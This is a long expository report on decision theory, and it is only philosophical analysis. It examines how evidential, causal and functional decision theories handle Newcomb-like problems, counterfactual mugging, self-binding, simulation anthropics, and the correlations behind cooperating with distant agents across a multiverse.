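Evidentialists can adopt this attitude to information without accepting the rest of FDT. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent hears that termites may have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and perfect predictor, who knows whether the house has termites, sends her a letter in just two cases: if the house is sound and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or if it has termites and she won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying would prove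 that the house is sound, so an EDT agent pays. But the policy of paying doesn't make termites less likely, and it costs her $1,000 whenever the house is sound. An evidentialist who judged policies by what she knew before the letter arrived would refuse to pay.

### The postal worker's news

Oesterheld's postal worker causes a similar problem for EDT agents. At a Δ of 0.2, a player who cooperates gives up $5 but expects $7.60 more from the other nineteen players. When the postal worker tells her that nearly all of them will defect, Δ falls close to zero, so she defects and the others do the same.

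Updateless players choose the policy that looked best before he spoke. Each gets $38 if they all cooperate whatever he tells them, but $5 if they all defect on hearing his news. They therefore cooperate whatever he says, so he can no longer truthfully report that nearly everyone will defect.

The policy can leave a player worse off, as it can in counterfactual mugging. An updateless player who turns out to be among nineteen committed defectors gets nothing, while each of them gets $7. She accepts this risk because, at a Δ of 0.2, the policy was worth $2.60 more than defecting. If she had known from the start that the others would defect whatever she did, she would have defected too.

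The same thing could happen to an agent who learns about distant civilisations by studying or simulating how intelligence evolves. By Neal's formula, an EDT agent in the two-player example stops cooperating once she knows as much as she would from 99 observations, because Δ has fallen to 1/100. She therefore has a reason to avoid such research, and perhaps to hope that nobody else is doing it either. An updateless agent can learn as much as she likes and still cooperate.

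She still uses what she learns. If she discovers that the strangers want theorems rather than paintings, she produces theorems. She can stop cooperating if she discovers that there are no strangers, because a policy of stopping in that case doesn't make her worse off in worlds where they exist.

### An agent whose choice depends on a coin

Johannes Treutlein devised the Coin Flip Creation problem to show that EDT can succeed where logical theories such as FDT fail. In the problem, a perfectly reliable being called Omega tosses a coin and then creates an agent. If the coin lands heads, Omega creates her so that she will take one box in this problem, and it puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If the coin lands tails, Omega creates her so that she will take both boxes, and it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent knows all this when she chooses.

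An EDT agent takes one box, because that would prove that the coin landed heads. A CDT agent takes both. On Treutlein's reading, so does an FDT agent, because the coin doesn't implement any decision procedure. Being updateless doesn't seem to help either, because no policy could have affected the toss. Yet everyone who takes one box gets a million, and Treutlein concludes that one-boxing is right.

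In a second version, Omega creates the agent in the same way but then simulates her choice and fills the box accordingly. The payoffs and the correlation are unchanged, but a logical theory would probably favour taking one box because Omega now simulates her procedure. Treutlein finds it odd that the right choice should depend on this extra step.

One published reply is that the agent in this story has nothing to decide. She will take one box if the coin lands heads and both if it lands tails, so asking what she should do is like asking what the coin should do. Treutlein had anticipated this objection and argued that physics determines everyone's choices, yet we deliberate anyway. His critic answered that in Newcomb's problem the agent's procedure, though fixed, determines the forecast, while here the coin determines the procedure.

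Another critic imagines three teachers, one for each decision theory, who each raise one child from a heads toss and one from a tails toss. Each teacher ends up with one rich child and one poor one. The EDT teacher's tails child intends to take one box but somehow takes both, so the critic concludes that EDT deserves no credit for the heads child's million. Treutlein replied that Omega might work by making the child accept or reject the teacher's arguments, so the child would never feel any conflict.

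In a third reply, a defender of UDT says he thinks the theory recommends taking one box after all. Omega would never have put a one-boxer into the tails world, so by taking one box, the agent settles that she is in the heads world. Treutlein answered that the same reasoning seems to recommend not smoking in the smoking lesion problem, which would make UDT hard to distinguish from an updateless form of EDT.

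That exchange is a bigger problem for the logical theories than the original puzzle, because supporters could not agree on what the theories recommend. The answer depends on what stays fixed when an agent supposes that her procedure has a different output, and there is no settled rule for that. The same uncertainty affects the case for cooperating across the multiverse. If evolution tends to produce cooperators in some kinds of world and defectors in others, distant agents' choices match ours partly because of something like Omega's coin. An EDT agent would count that part of the match, but it is unclear whether an FDT agent should.

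### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz's best-known example is blackmail. Someone can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer, and she will never be in a similar position again. According to Schwarz, FDT advises her to refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. He objects that she is already being blackmailed, so she can no longer avoid it.

FDT does not always give this advice. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who demands $1,000 and can do $1,000,000 of damage. Suppose that people who would pay always receive the demand, and people who would refuse receive it only when the blackmailer misjudges them. Refusing is the better policy if the blackmailer misjudges fewer than one in a thousand of those who would refuse. If the demand is $1 and the damage is the same, the threshold is one in a million. Schwarz's blackmailer is fallible, so an FDT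 agent might well pay the dollar. His objection still applies to larger demands and more accurate blackmailers, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their agent would refuse even after receiving the letter.

A commenter on Schwarz's post defended FDT by arguing that its apparent failures involve impossible situations, since a perfect blackmailer would never have targeted someone who refuses. With an imperfect blackmailer, the commenter added, refusal turns out badly only in the rarer cases. Schwarz replied that he had imperfect predictors in mind. He agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but thinks it better to judge a theory by how well it does in each decision problem, however the agent came to face it. By that test, a cooperator in the multiverse always does worse than a defector, because the strangers' choices are part of the problem she faces.

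His technical objections concern the impossible suppositions that FDT requires. In mathematics, anything follows from a contradiction, so if an agent supposes that her decision function has an output it can't have, she could infer both that the box is full and that it is empty. She would also need to know how much else to change, such as the function's outputs in other problems. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that mathematicians reason well about open conjectures, although either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. This answer helps an agent who hasn't yet worked out what she will do, but it helps less once she knows, and Yudkowsky and Soares want their agent to keep one-boxing even when she is almost sure that she will.

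### Where an updateless agent should start

An updateless agent judges policies from before she had certain information, so she must decide how far back to go. This choice matters for the ranked civilisations, whose mercy broke down once the strongest knew its rank. Suppose a civilisation loses 10 units of value by sparing a weaker one, which gains 100. If a civilisation thinks it is equally likely to be the stronger or the weaker of a pair, it expects to gain 45 from a shared policy of mercy. If it judges from that position, it spares the weaker one even after learning that it is the strongest. But it may always have been the strongest, and so may never have been ignorant of its rank.

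The mathematics allows an earlier starting point. The formulas require a set of probabilities, but nobody needs to have held them. Someone still has to choose them, and the advice can change with that choice. For example, in counterfactual mugging with a perfect predictor, paying is the better policy only if the starting probability of heads is above 1/101.

If an agent judges policies from a point before she existed, her own existence is also at stake. In a case that Schwarz calls Procreation, having children would make an agent's life miserable, though she would still prefer that life to never having existed. She has reason to think that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, she would probably not exist, so FDT advises her to have them and be miserable. The commenter objected that this implies an endless line of ancestors who all chose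 misery for the same reason, but Schwarz's case requires only a significant probability that the father reasoned this way. An agent who judged from the beginning of her own life would take her existence as given and could decline to have children.

At an even earlier point, the agent would not yet have values. She could judge policies by the values she has now, or by an average of all the values she might have had. Averaging would make her care about art and theorems from the start, which removes the conflict just as giving a causalist impartial goals would. The suffering-reducer can instead keep her own values and still favour a policy of mutual help, as long as the artistic agent's policy depends on the same procedure as hers.

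She can choose her policy from the standpoint of her own birth, without going back any further. No agent begins life knowing what distant strangers will choose, so a policy of cooperating can already look best at that point, and she can keep to it whatever she later learns about them.

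## Is it a Newcomb problem that every agent is born into?

Judging policies from the standpoint of her own birth can lead an updateless agent to cooperate. A causal agent gains nothing by doing this, because no resolution she made at birth would change what distant strangers do. This contrast suggests that every agent is born into a Newcomb problem with the rest of the multiverse. That idea combines three claims: the dilemma is a Newcomb problem, an agent is in it from the start of its life, and this is true of all agents. The claims need separate arguments because one can accept some and reject the rest.

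### How the other prisoner becomes a predictor

Lewis argues by relabelling. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, three facts describe one player's situation:

1. She can take a thousand dollars or leave them.
2. She may also receive a million, but nothing she does now affects whether she will.
3. She receives the million if and only if the other player leaves his thousand.

Newcomb's problem has the same first two facts, but the third is that she receives the million if and only if somebody predicts that she will leave the thousand.

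Lewis then removes from this third fact whatever makes no difference to her decision. The timing of the prediction doesn't matter, and nobody needs to make one. A machine could run some process and release the money according to the result, or the people who fill the box could follow the result without thinking of it as a forecast. The million only has to depend on whether some process produces a result that *would warrant* a prediction that she leaves the thousand.

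Simulation is his prime example of such a process. A predictor could put a replica of the player in a replica of her situation and see whether it takes its thousand. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, or perhaps a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. Even a poor replica will do, and the easiest one to find is another person in the same position, such as the other prisoner. If the other prisoner's choice is the predictive process, it warrants the prediction that she will leave her thousand if he leaves his, which is the third fact of the prisoner's dilemma. He can say the same about her, so the dilemma consists of two Newcomb problems side by side.

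The same relabelling works for larger games. For a player in Hofstadter's game, the transparent box holds $5, and the opaque box holds $2 for each of the other nineteen players who answers C. For the suffering-reducer, the transparent box holds the 1 unit she can produce for her own values, and the opaque box holds whatever distant agents produce for them. She will never see what they produce, but she cares about it. Each of the million agents faces such a problem, and each agent's choice helps determine what the others' opaque boxes hold.

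### What a player must believe about the other

The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel objected in 1985 that not every prisoner's dilemma fits this description. *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (Badici, 2023) sets out Sobel's argument and defends Lewis against it. Sobel considered players who are nearly certain that they will choose alike. Twins who think alike face a Newcomb problem, because each twin's choice is evidence of the other's. But a player might be nearly certain that she will cooperate and, on separate grounds, nearly certain that the other player will too. She then expects their choices to match without regarding hers as evidence of the other player's.

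Suppose she is 99% sure that each of them will cooperate. The chance that they match is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 98%. But if she imagines defecting, she is still 99% sure that the other will cooperate, so Δ is zero.

Badici accepts that such cases exist but argues that they don't refute Lewis, because Lewis was talking about players who reason similarly, while Sobel's players only have to make the same decision. Lewis's measure of average reliability also distinguishes the two kinds of case. For Sobel's player, the choices match with probability 0.99 if she cooperates and 0.01 if she defects, so the average is one half, no better than chance.

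Sobel's distinction matters for the multiverse. An astronomer might establish that nearly all civilisations cooperate, and a civilisation might know from its own history that it will too. Neither fact would make that civilisation's choice evidence about what the others choose.

José Luis Bermúdez made a more ambitious objection in 2013. He argued that a prisoner's dilemma cannot be a Newcomb problem. In Newcomb's problem, the player knows that her million depends on a prediction of her choice. To have comparable knowledge in a prisoner's dilemma, she must be confident that the other player is enough like her to serve as a simulation. But then she regards the two outcomes in which they choose differently as practically impossible, and in his view a game with only two serious possibilities is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

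Badici answers that Lewis never required such confidence. Lewis's argument requires only that the million depend on *some* potentially predictive process, even a weak one. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, also concludes that Bermúdez's argument is unsound and that Lewis was right.

The probabilities in the multiverse-wide dilemma support this reply. Suppose the suffering-reducer, who can give up 1 to provide 100, thinks the artistic agent has a 51% chance of cooperating if she cooperates and a 49% chance if she doesn't. If she is undecided, each of the four outcomes has a probability of about a quarter, so she can take them all seriously. But the difference between the two chances, Δ, is 0.02, which is twice what an EDT agent needs to cooperate. Bermúdez's objection is stronger for exact copies, but even then a CDT agent will insist on considering all four outcomes,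 so calling two of them impossible assumes an answer to the question in dispute.

Bermúdez later drew a different contrast, arguing that a prisoner plays against somebody who is also choosing, while Newcomb's predictor merely responds to the player and has no preferences about the outcome. Badici replies that the predictor could have forecast otherwise and presumably prefers to be right. That gives her preferences, but not necessarily those of a prisoner. Sobel's *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* limits the claim to versions in which the predictor, like the player, prefers correctly predicted one-boxing to correctly predicted two-boxing. Distant agents do have preferences and make their own choices. The doubt is about whether Newcomb's predictor counts as a player, so it does not threaten the claim that each distant agent faces a Newcomb problem.

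### When the likeness is weak

Lewis's average reliability equals (1 + Δ)/2, so it translates directly into the correlations used for the multiverse. For the suffering-reducer and one stranger, three cases are possible:

| Δ | Average reliability | Evidence about the stranger | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | None | Defect | Defect |
| 0.005 | 0.5025 | Some, but too little | Defect | Defect |
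| 0.02 | 0.51 | Enough | Cooperate | Defect |

Lewis was willing to count all three cases as versions of Newcomb's problem, including the "non-problem" in which nobody has a reason to cooperate. Defining a Newcomb-like problem as one where the act is evidence about something valuable excludes the top row. Badici notes that the definition could also require the theories to conflict, which would leave only the bottom row.

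In one of Badici's examples, the transparent box holds $1,000 and the opaque box holds either $1,100 or nothing. Causal and evidential decision theory then conflict only if the predictor's reliability exceeds about 0.95. Similarly, when an agent gives up 1 unit to provide 1.1, the theories conflict only if Δ exceeds about 0.91.

Calling the multiverse-wide dilemma a Newcomb problem is a weak claim, since any correlation between the agents' choices makes it one in the ordinary sense. But this alone doesn't give anyone a reason to cooperate. Even an evidentialist in a large population will defect if the correlation ratio is too low.

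### Copied tonight

Whether an agent is in the dilemma from birth depends on when it could have committed itself to an action. Oesterheld describes a case in which a causal agent still has time to do so. One morning, the perfectly reliable Omega tells you that tomorrow you will play the donation game with copies of yourself, which it will make tonight, atom by atom. The payoffs are a thousand times higher than usual, so answering C gives each of the other players $2,000 and answering D gives you $5,000. Omega also leaves you a short book on how to commit yourself to any action by self-hypnosis.

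An evidentialist can ignore the book, as can anyone who values the copies' money as much as her own. A selfish causalist should read it at once. With nineteen copies, she can expect $5,000 if she does nothing, because by tomorrow no player will be able to influence another and all twenty will defect. If she hypnotises herself this morning, the copies will inherit her commitment, all twenty players will cooperate, and she will receive $38,000.

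The same book is worthless the next day, because once the copies exist, hypnotising herself would change only her own answer and cost her $5,000. If she had committed herself in time, she would now gain $5,000 by breaking the commitment, so it has to be one she can't undo.

She need not wait for Omega to warn her. Oesterheld describes a general rule, for which he cites Yudkowsky and the philosopher Christopher Meacham among others. At some time *t*, a causal agent resolves that from now on she will do whatever she would have bound herself at *t* to do in the situation she then faces. This single resolution covers problems that she has never imagined, provided that her resolution at *t* can still affect the copies or predictions involved. Suppose *t* is this morning:

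| Source of the link | Does her resolution reach it? |
|---|---|
| Someone copies her tonight | Yes |
| A predictor will examine her next week | Yes |
| A predictor examined her yesterday | No, but an earlier resolution could have |
| A predictor read her genes at birth | No, and no resolution of hers ever could |
| Distant strangers reason as she does | No, and nothing anyone here did ever could |

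In counterfactual mugging, a predictor pays people who would have given him $100 had a coin landed the other way. This problem can belong to the second row or the third. If the predictor models a future version of the agent, she can cause the model to pay by committing to pay now. If he modelled her in the past, a causal agent has no reason to commit, even though she doesn't know how the coin landed. Oesterheld thinks she should commit in both cases, because committing would be evidence that the predictor expects her to pay.

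The genetic predictor comes from Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*. They point out that if the predictor goes by the agent's DNA, committing to one-boxing at any time after birth has no causal effect on the prediction. Even a causalist who considered the problem as a newborn would take both boxes. She would reach a different answer only if she imagined choosing her own genes before she existed. An agent is therefore born into this Newcomb problem even without a multiverse.

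Distant civilisations are even further beyond the agent's causal influence than her genes. Someone could have changed the genes before the predictor read them, but the civilisations do not descend from the agent or from anything her ancestors could have altered. Oesterheld says that self-binding does not cover problems that "do not start in the future", and so it does not commit a causal agent to cooperating across the multiverse.

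An infant is too late from birth to influence the other players, but that doesn't mean she is already playing. She has no view about distant strangers and isn't choosing between producing 1 unit of value and producing 100. She faces that choice later, when she can help and understands what her choice might indicate.

An agent can do something to create the resemblance, since studying decision theory may lead her to reason more like some of the strangers. But this changes only her own reasoning. The strangers would have reasoned as they do even if she had never studied it, whereas her copies resemble her tomorrow because of what she does today. A causal agent cares whether her actions affect how the others reason, not who created the resemblance.

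### Could anyone have bound her sooner?

If an agent comes into existence too late to benefit from modifying herself, perhaps her maker could have acted in time. Oesterheld notes that a causal decision theorist who programs an artificial agent has the same reasons to shape its decisions as she would have to modify herself. If she expects others to copy the program or predict its behavior from its code, she should make it cooperate with its copies and take one box in Newcomb's problem.

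But a program that helps distant strangers works against her values. Each time it helps, it gives up 1 unit of what she values and causes nothing in return, because she can't affect the strangers' programmers any more than she can affect the strangers. The same is true of a parent who shares her child's values, so the previous generation faces the same dilemma. An evidentialist could treat her choice of program as evidence about what distant programmers choose, but she would have cooperated on those grounds anyway.

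Someone who has the strangers' values does benefit from binding the agent. A mother who loves art, for example, would gain by raising a suffering-reducer to build societies full of art. She wants the art for its own sake, so this is ordinary causal reasoning and doesn't depend on what any stranger does.

Natural selection can commit creatures to cooperating even though it has no goals. Oesterheld imagines a planet where near-copies of its inhabitants constantly appear and play donation games with one another, and where the number of new copies is proportional to the payoffs. With the payoffs from Hofstadter's game, a cooperator among copies earns $38 and a causalist among copies earns $5, so if the two types began in equal numbers, cooperators would make up 88% of the next generation. He thinks Earth is a little like this, because reproduction and upbringing create people who resemble one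 another. However, evolution could produce the same result more simply by making creatures help their relatives, without any reasoning about correlations.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to what their choice indicates about the choices of others. In prisoner's dilemma experiments in the style of Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, which Oesterheld cites, players defected 97% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 84% when they knew the other had cooperated, and only 63% when they didn't know. We would expect this pattern if people treat their own choice as evidence about the other player's, since they no longer need that evidence once they know what the other player chose. However, the standard explanation is that the players were irrational, and Oesterheld himself doubts that people have strong intuitions of this kind in daily life.

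Even if selection did give us such intuitions, it did so through games with neighbours. If we count genes across the whole multiverse, helping similar reasoners elsewhere to reproduce would be an advantage, but Oesterheld suspects that hardly any creature with human abilities or less can benefit genes outside its own surroundings. Selection in any one region also works through the offspring creatures leave there, and a creature that used its resources to help distant strangers would, if anything, leave fewer.

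### Agents who are not in the dilemma

The weakest part of the claim is that it covers every agent. Someone who cares only about her own planet doesn't face a Newcomb-like problem with distant agents, however closely they resemble her. Her choice may be excellent evidence about what happens a trillion light years away, but she doesn't value anything that happens there.

An agent who can't do anything for anyone else's values isn't in the dilemma either, because she has no cooperative act to choose, though strangers may still have a reason to help her. Many animals are probably excluded both because they can't help distant agents and because they couldn't form the idea of doing so.

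An agent with no similar reasoners anywhere makes choices that correlate with no one else's. This could happen in a small universe with few civilisations, or to a mind so unusual that its conclusions are no evidence about anyone else's. Lewis also mentions the case where both players tend to choose at random. Two such players may have exactly the same habits and still learn nothing about each other from a particular choice.

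A causalist, on the other hand, still faces a Newcomb problem, because her defecting is evidence that others who reason like her are defecting. She can accept this and hold that the right choice is to defect.

People can also enter and leave the dilemma during their lives. Someone who starts caring about the whole universe at forty enters it then, and may leave it if she later learns exactly what the distant agents will do. A more defensible claim would cover only agents who care about distant regions, can promote others' values, and get evidence about others' choices from their own. There may be many such agents, but few of them meet all three conditions at birth.

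### Branches that have not yet split

A causal agent who meets these conditions can't influence distant civilisations that already exist. But on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, she will soon have an enormous number of near-copies that she can influence, because every branch that splits off after today contains someone who descends from her present self. Oesterheld suggests that she could bind these later selves to cooperate with one another, so that a weaker form of multiverse-wide cooperation would appeal even to causalists.

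To see how much weaker it is, suppose the suffering-reducer expects that in thirty years she will care only about art in a share *q* of the branches, and only about suffering in the rest. In each branch, her later self can produce either 1 unit for her own values at that time or 100 units for the other values. If all her later selves follow their own values, suffering-reduction gets an average of 1 − *q* units. If she binds them all to help each other, it gets 100*q*. By her present values, binding them is better when *q* is above 1/101, or about 1%.

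But she does better if she binds only the art-lovers, so that they reduce suffering while the others carry on as before. This yields 100*q* + 1 − *q*. A causal agent who judges by her current values alone would choose this one-sided arrangement if she could enforce it. Mutual help becomes attractive to her if any rule she imposes must bind all her later selves, or if she already gives some weight to whatever they will come to value.

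The argument may not depend much on there being many worlds, either. If she weights branches as she would weight probabilities, her calculation is the same when only one of these futures will happen and she doesn't know which. The calculation then supports making plans that would survive her changing her mind.

Her commitment also affects none of the partners that matter most, because they are in branches that separated long ago or in distant regions of space.

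### Being someone else's simulation

A causal agent might also cooperate because she isn't sure where she is. If Newcomb's predictor works by simulating people, then somebody who seems to be facing two boxes may be the simulation. In that case her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Cooper and colleagues give the arithmetic for an agent who thinks the two possibilities equally likely. One-boxing brings a million more if she is the simulation and a thousand less if she is real, so on average it is better by

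$$0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 0.5 \times 1{,}000 = 499{,}500$$

Any credence above 1/1001 that she is the simulation would be enough. As Oesterheld notes, the argument assumes that a simulated agent would care about the real agent's money.

Less reliable predictors require a more complicated scenario. Suppose the predictor is right 75% of the time because he tosses a coin, decides at random whether to fill the box after heads, and simulates the agent after tails. After tails there are two of her, one simulated and one real. Philosophers disagree about how she should divide her credence. "Halfers" keep heads and tails at one half each, which gives her a credence of one quarter that she is simulated. "Thirders" count the expected number of agents in each position, which gives one third, and CDT recommends one-boxing with either credence.

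Cooper and colleagues extend this approach by having an agent treat anything that depends on her choice as though it contained a simulation of her. If she also uses a generalised form of thirding, CDT can endorse the policy that looked best in advance by EDT's standard whenever the dependence is smooth enough.

For distant strangers the method gives a neat result, which follows from its arithmetic although the paper does not discuss the case. Suppose we model the artistic agent as copying the suffering-reducer's choice with probability Δ and otherwise choosing independently. There is one real suffering-reducer and an expected Δ simulated ones, so her credence that she is simulated is Δ/(1 + Δ). Cooperating produces 100 for her values if she is simulated and costs her 1 if she is real. On average it gains her

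$$\frac{100\Delta - 1}{1 + \Delta}$$

This is positive when Δ exceeds 1/100, which is also the evidentialist's threshold. So a causalist with these beliefs about where she might be would cooperate whenever an evidentialist would.

But CDT can also endorse other policies. In an example from the paper, twins Dorothea and Theodora play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0. Theodora chooses twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each time, her choice depends on Dorothea's probability of cooperating, as if she simulated Dorothea three times and usually followed the majority. Dorothea's credence that she is one of the six simulations is therefore 6/7.

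Three policies are then stable, meaning that if Dorothea expects to follow one of them, she has no causal reason to depart from it. Under the example's payoffs, always defecting is worth about 2.08 to her, cooperating about 36% of the time is worth about 1.68, and cooperating about 88% of the time is worth about 2.19. The last is the best of all her policies and the second is the worst. So with modified beliefs about her location, Dorothea can choose well, but she can also settle on a bad policy.

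The method also fails in some problems where a tiny change in the agent's policy can abruptly change another agent's behaviour, because no reasonable beliefs about her location lead CDT to endorse the best policy. Cooper and colleagues prove this for any theory of such beliefs on which an agent thinks she might be any exact copy of herself that could exist, and never thinks she might be in a situation that has no chance of arising.

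The harder question is whether the suffering-reducer could sincerely hold the beliefs she needs. Cooper and colleagues note that even twins with differently coloured shoes cause trouble, because a twin who looks down can tell that she isn't the other one. They therefore allow an agent to think she might be something whose observations differ from hers, because whatever acts exactly as she does may deserve to count as a copy. Distant strangers differ from her far more than the twins differ from each other, and they don't act exactly as she does. Their choices can correlate with hers without any of them simulating her. To use the method, she would have to treat a convenient model of the correlation as a serious hypothesis about where she is.

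She might have independent reasons to think that a powerful civilisation is simulating her to decide how to treat others. That would give her an ordinary causal reason to cooperate, but her choice could then affect the simulators, and the dilemma was supposed to be with agents she can never affect.

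## Are our choices correlated with those of distant strangers?

Agents whom the suffering-reducer can never affect matter to her decision only if her choice is evidence about theirs. This report has so far taken the correlations Δ*o* (with agents who have other values) and Δ*s* (with agents who share hers) as given. In a large population, an evidentialist gains by cooperating only if Δ*o*/Δ*s* is greater than what she gives up divided by what she provides, which is 1/100 for the suffering-reducer. A sceptic can therefore accept that our choices are evidence about distant strangers and still reject cooperation, if they are far stronger evidence about strangers who share our values than about those who don't.

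### Near-copies and their values

Treutlein writes that a universe with vast numbers of civilisations probably contains agents very similar to humans, so our actions are evidence about theirs. A sceptic can accept this but reply that such agents probably share our values. Their existence wouldn't show that anyone with different goals deliberates as we do.

Oesterheld replies that two agents only have to be alike in whatever affects their reasoning. A near-copy that has forgotten a childhood memory, plays better basketball or receives Hofstadter's letter in a different typeface will still almost certainly give the same answer. He thinks a difference in values may not matter either, because an agent can follow EDT whatever it wants and whatever method it uses to assign probabilities.

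This shows that agents with other values could reason as we do, but the inequality depends on how many do. Suppose the suffering-reducer's choice matches that of everyone who reasons as she does and is independent of everyone else's. Δ*s* is then the share of suffering-reducers who reason as she does, and Δ*o* is the share of other agents who do. If values and ways of reasoning are statistically independent, Δ*s* and Δ*o* are equal and she should cooperate. She should defect only if her way of reasoning is more than a hundred times as common among suffering-reducers as among other agents.

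Near-copies lower the ratio. Suppose one agent in 10,000 in every group reasons somewhat as she does, with a correlation of 0.01, so that the average correlation across each group is one in a million. If there are also near-copies who match her perfectly and all want to reduce suffering, the ratio falls to 1/100 when they make up 99 in a million of the suffering-reducers. In a very large space they should be much rarer than that, because an agent can want less suffering without resembling her in any other way. If the many-worlds interpretation is right, though, recently separated branches are full of near-copies, and the result depends on how much weight those branches get.

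### What an agent learns from her own act

An agent who already knows her reasons for acting may learn little about anyone else from her own choice. The tickle defence uses this point to answer the objection that EDT gives bad medical advice, and a sceptic can use it to argue against cooperating with distant agents.

Suppose the suffering-reducer and a group of distant agents all have the same temperament, which is equally likely to be generous or grudging. Generous agents cooperate 60% of the time and grudging ones 40%. If she doesn't know which temperament she has, cooperating raises her credence that she is generous to 60%, and she expects 52% of the others to cooperate. If she defects, she expects 48%. Δ is therefore 0.04, four times what she needs in the two-player game. But if she knows that she is generous, she expects 60% of them to cooperate whatever she does, and Δ is zero.

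Most people know their own temperament fairly well, so not much correlation from shared temperament should remain once they take that knowledge into account. Correlation from shared reasoning is harder to remove, because nobody knows where a piece of reasoning leads before finishing it. While someone is still working out whether the case for cooperating is sound, her conclusion will be evidence about what everyone else working through the same case will conclude.

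The sceptic can wait until she has finished assessing the case for cooperating. If she finds it sound, she expects similar reasoners to have found it sound too, so she might as well defect and still expect them to cooperate. But similar reasoners can reach this further conclusion by the same steps. If she reaches it, she should expect that many of them have too, just as Dennis should expect Dana to write her own name into the rule. The correlation disappears only if she has good grounds for thinking that she alone takes this last step, in which case EDT recommends defecting.

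Under Oesterheld's rule, an act is evidence only about agents moved by the same reason. He adds that we see these correlations more clearly when we know our reasons from the inside. On this view, an agent in the dilemma who knows her own reasons can tell which agents her act is evidence about.

An EDT agent can then reach the same verdict that the FDT agent reached earlier by ignoring a shared temperament. If the suffering-reducer recognises in herself the habits and feelings that suffering-reducers share, these no longer add to Δ*s*. Cooperating can become the better choice, provided that Δ*o* comes from shared reasoning and does not change.

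Knowing her reasons can also count against cooperating. If she cooperated because of an argument that only suffering-reducers would find persuasive, her choice would be evidence only about other suffering-reducers. By her own values, she would then lose whatever those agents gave up and gain nothing in return.

### Rare thinkers

Perhaps few agents ever consider dilemmas like this, and those who do may be peculiar in different ways. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) describes a hypothetical mystical brand, X, that compels anyone who bears it to cooperate with every other bearer of X. Bearers of X need not cooperate with bearers of another brand, Y, even if the two brands are otherwise identical. Believers in superrationality could likewise be divided into groups whose choices give no evidence about what the other groups will choose.

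Against this, Oesterheld has his billion weakly correlated agents and the 10 million extra cooperators among them. His multiplication is right, but whether the suffering-reducer should welcome those 10 million depends on who they are. Suppose the billion agents are divided equally among ten value systems, so that 100 million of them share her values, and each gives up 1 unit to provide 100 for one of the other systems. Each row below has 10 million more cooperators:

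| Δ*s* | Δ*o* | Gain to her values | Loss to her values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100 million | 1 million |
| 9.2% | 0.092% | 9.2 million | 9.2 million |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 10 million |

The brands don't necessarily cause a problem. If there are a hundred, each with the same mix of values, her brand makes up a hundredth of the suffering-reducers and a hundredth of everyone else, so the ratio stays at 1. But if each value system has its own brand, her situation is the one in the bottom row.

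Some people distrust any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by a vast number, because it reminds them of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for money and promises an astronomical reward that he is almost certainly unable to deliver. Oesterheld thinks the resemblance is superficial. If each of a million balls in a box has an independent 1/1,000 chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains between 900 and 1,100 blue balls. Similarly, a small correlation with each of a billion agents makes it very likely that many of them choose as we do, as long as the correlations are mostly independent. If the correlations all depend on a single fact, such as whether reasoning of this kind ever carries over from one species to another, we do face a small chance of a huge effect. The expected value is the same in both cases, so this possibility should trouble people who are wary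 of relying on small chances more than it troubles an ordinary evidentialist.

Our ignorance of distant civilisations strengthens the case for correlation. Neal's formula gives a low Δ to someone who has observed many members of a population, but nobody has observed any distant civilisation make this choice. Someone who initially considers every share of cooperators from 0% to 100% equally likely has the equivalent of two observations, so her Δ is a third. However, the formula assumes that she is a typical member of the population, which the sceptic denies.

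To quantify that disagreement, suppose she is sure that she is typical of reflective suffering-reducers but thinks there is only a 2% chance that she is typical of reflective agents in general. Then Δ*s* is 1/3 and Δ*o* is 2% of 1/3, so the ratio is 0.02, and she should still cooperate. At her payoffs, the sceptic would have to make her more than 99% confident that her reasoning is no evidence about agents with other values, which is a lot of confidence to have about minds nobody has seen. With the less generous payoffs that Nguyen and colleagues use, where the break-even ratio is about a third, she would need to be only about 67% confident.

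### Could the correlation be negative?

If our cooperating made some distant agents *less* likely to cooperate, it could do harm beyond the sacrifice itself. (Agents who want the opposite of what we want are a separate worry. Their choices may match ours perfectly well, and what hurts us is the use they make of help.)

Oesterheld doesn't find negative correlation plausible as a general pattern. Suppose you believe that about 0.1% of the evolved agents who have thought about multiverse-wide cooperation decide to cooperate, and you then learn that one of them, picked at random, did. You would naturally raise your estimate slightly. If that agent's choice were negatively correlated with the others', you would have to lower your estimate instead. He sees no reason why evolution would produce many agents who reason as we do and then do the opposite, though some may exist.

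Oesterheld explains why an agent can't secure everyone else's cooperation by making her choice negatively correlated with theirs and then defecting. To create that correlation, she would have to find out what the others do and then do the opposite, which commits her to *cooperating* when they defect. If she commits to defecting whatever happens, her choice isn't correlated with anybody's. He compares the idea to promising to output the hundredth digit of π and then outputting 6 in the hope of making that digit a 6. An agent whose choice already correlates positively with the others' has a further problem, since her decision to modify herself would be evidence that they are modifying themselves too.

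#### How negative can it get?

Oesterheld also states a mathematical limit without proving it. Let *X*ᵢ be 1 if agent *i* cooperates and 0 if it defects, and let *p*ᵢ be its probability of cooperating. The covariance of two agents' choices is positive if the choices tend to match and negative if they tend to differ. It equals *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) times the Δ between agent *i*'s choice and the other agent's, so covariance and Δ always have the same sign.

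The limit follows from the fact that no variance is negative, including the variance of the total number of cooperators among *n* agents:

$$0 \le \mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i X_i\Big) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(X_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(X_i, X_j)$$

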